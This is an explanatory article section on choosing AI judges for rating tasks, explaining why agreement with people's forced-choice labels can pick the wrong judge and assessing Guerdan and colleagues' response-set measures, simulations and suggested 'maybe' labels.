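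Language models have strong habits when the choice is arbitrary. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), 38 of 43 model versions picked 7 more often than any other number when choosing from 1 to 10. The study doesn't establish that these habits predict errors on other tasks.

### Choosing an AI judge

Developers often choose an AI judge by checking how well its labels match people's. Guerdan and colleagues give an example in which this check leads developers to pick the wrong judge. The table shows how people and two AI judges respond to one item, with each judge's percentages taken over repeated runs.

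| | Only yes | Only no | Both | Choice when both are reasonable | Yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 50% | 10% | no | 40% |
| Judge W | 40% | 50% | 10% | yes | 50% |
| Judge Z | 0% | 60% | 40% | yes | 40% |

Judge W has the same response sets as people and differs from them only in how it breaks ties. Judge Z never treats yes as the only reasonable answer, yet it looks like the better judge because its answers match people's exactly.

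To find out how often this happens, the researchers tested nine commercial language models on eleven rating tasks. The tasks covered the toxicity of comments, logical relations between sentences, the quality of news summaries, factual accuracy and the quality of replies in conversations. Each model rated every item ten times when asked for one label and ten times when asked for all reasonable labels.

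They compared four kinds of agreement measure. The standard kind, which includes Cohen's kappa and the plain rate of agreement, compares the most common human label with the judge's. The second kind compares the full distribution of single labels, for example by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The third, called coverage, checks whether the judge's answer is among the labels that a large enough share of people consider reasonable. The fourth, which they recommend, uses mean squared error to compare how often each label appears in people's response sets and in the judge's.

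They then tested how well the judge ranked highest by each measure could decide which outputs to filter out and estimate how many outputs have some property. For both tasks, an output counts as toxic, for example, if the share of response sets that include "toxic" reaches a chosen cutoff.

The datasets contained only forced choices from people, so the researchers had to simulate the human response sets. They used a parameter β, the probability that a rater who picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. At β = 0.3, 30% of the people who said "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". They varied β over the wide range they had measured in the AI judges, which ran from 0.10 to 0.53 for the fluency of summaries.

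Judges chosen by standard validation performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by the recommended measure. In an example from Guerdan's code repository for the paper, the best judge, o3-mini, ranked fourth under the standard method. When the researchers simulated 50 judges, all the measures worked about equally well if people and judges broke ties in the same direction. The standard measures did poorly when people and judges broke ties in opposite directions, which supports the explanation in the table.

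The 31% is a maximum, and on some tasks a standard measure picked the best judge. The recommended measure also has an advantage in these tests, because the two practical jobs are scored on response sets. On summary fluency at β = 0, where people's response sets contain only the label they picked, one version of KL divergence selected GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its estimate of the share of fluent summaries was off by 28 percentage points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The problem was that GPT-3.5 Turbo's response sets differed from its forced choices, so a developer who used the forced choices for the estimate would probably have avoided much of the error.

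The simulated response sets are also simplified. Raters who picked the positive label never also accept the negative one. According to the appendix, the share β of raters who picked the negative label get a response set containing only the positive label, instead of both. This affects the recommended measure, which uses both labels, but not the two practical jobs, which use only the positive label.

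The advice for developers who have only forced choices is inconsistent. The main text of the earlier version recommends KL divergence calculated in one direction, a figure caption in its appendix favours the opposite direction, and the code repository recommends Jensen-Shannon divergence instead.

Simulated rater errors had little effect on which judge ranked first, but the simulation assumed that only people make errors. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that AI judges give inconsistent ratings from one run to the next.

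### Learning the map from a small subset

If a dataset already contains forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting both a forced choice and a response set for a small part of it. In their experiments, 100 such pairs (200 according to the appendix) were enough to choose judges almost as good as those chosen with complete response sets.

F has no inverse, so they use the pairs to estimate a reverse map, from the label a rater picked to the response set behind it. Suppose 100 raters in the subset said no, and 30 of them would also have accepted yes. If 40% of raters say yes to another item, the developer estimates that 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 58% would accept yes. With 100 raters, the standard error of the 30% is about 5 percentage points, so sampling error is not the main difficulty.

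A bigger difficulty is that the method uses the same reverse map for every item in a task. The correct map depends on how many raters are undecided, even if those raters always split evenly between the labels. In the 30/30/40 population, 40% of the raters who say yes would also accept no. On an item where 80% accept only yes, 10% accept only no and 10% accept both, about 6% of the raters who say yes would also accept no. Applying the map from the 30/30/40 population to this item would put the share of raters who accept no at 49%, when the true share is 20%.

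Guerdan and colleagues report that a fixed map works well in practice. But their simulation used the same β for every item in a task, so the assumption of a fixed map was true by construction. A developer could estimate separate maps for items with close votes and items with lopsided votes, but this would require more pairs.

The method also assumes that all raters resolve indecision in the same way. Suppose half the raters say yes 90% of the time when undecided and the other half say yes 10% of the time. If every item gets a random mix of both groups, undecided raters split evenly on average, and a shared map gives the right totals. If each group instead rates a different response, and opinion on both responses is 30% yes, 30% no and 40% undecided, one response gets 66% yes answers and the other gets 34%. Under a shared map, this gap would appear to be a difference between the responses,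 and converting the shares into harm scores with the logistic formula would put them 1.3 units apart.

Linking items would show that one group says yes more often, but not why, because a rater who says yes whenever undecided looks the same as one with a low threshold for harm. To tell them apart, the developer would need response sets from each rater. Collecting 50 pairs from each of MultiPref's 227 raters would take 11,350 pairs, more than a quarter of the number of judgements in the whole dataset.

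People may also leave reasonable labels out of their response sets. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, cite survey research showing that people asked to "select all that apply" tend to pick the first plausible option and give little thought to the rest. They instead asked 480 people to answer yes, no or unsure for each of the ten digits that an image might show. On average, 42% of raters were unsure about at least one digit when the image was designed to be ambiguous, compared with 14% for ordinary handwritten digits. The raters did not have to choose a single digit, so the data don't show how undecided people choose when they have to pick one.

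For new data, Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" or "tie" label and telling raters to use it whenever both of the other labels are reasonable. Each response set then has its own label and doesn't need to be reconstructed. In their simulations, one rating per item with such a label was as useful as three without it. But the benefit depends on the instruction. Bansal and colleagues told people to use "equal" sparingly, which brings back some of the forced choices the label should remove.

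A developer who cannot collect new labels can repeat the analysis with different assumptions about undecided raters and check whether the conclusions change. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) similarly varied their prior assumptions about AI judges. The resulting rankings of language models were robust on many datasets but not all.
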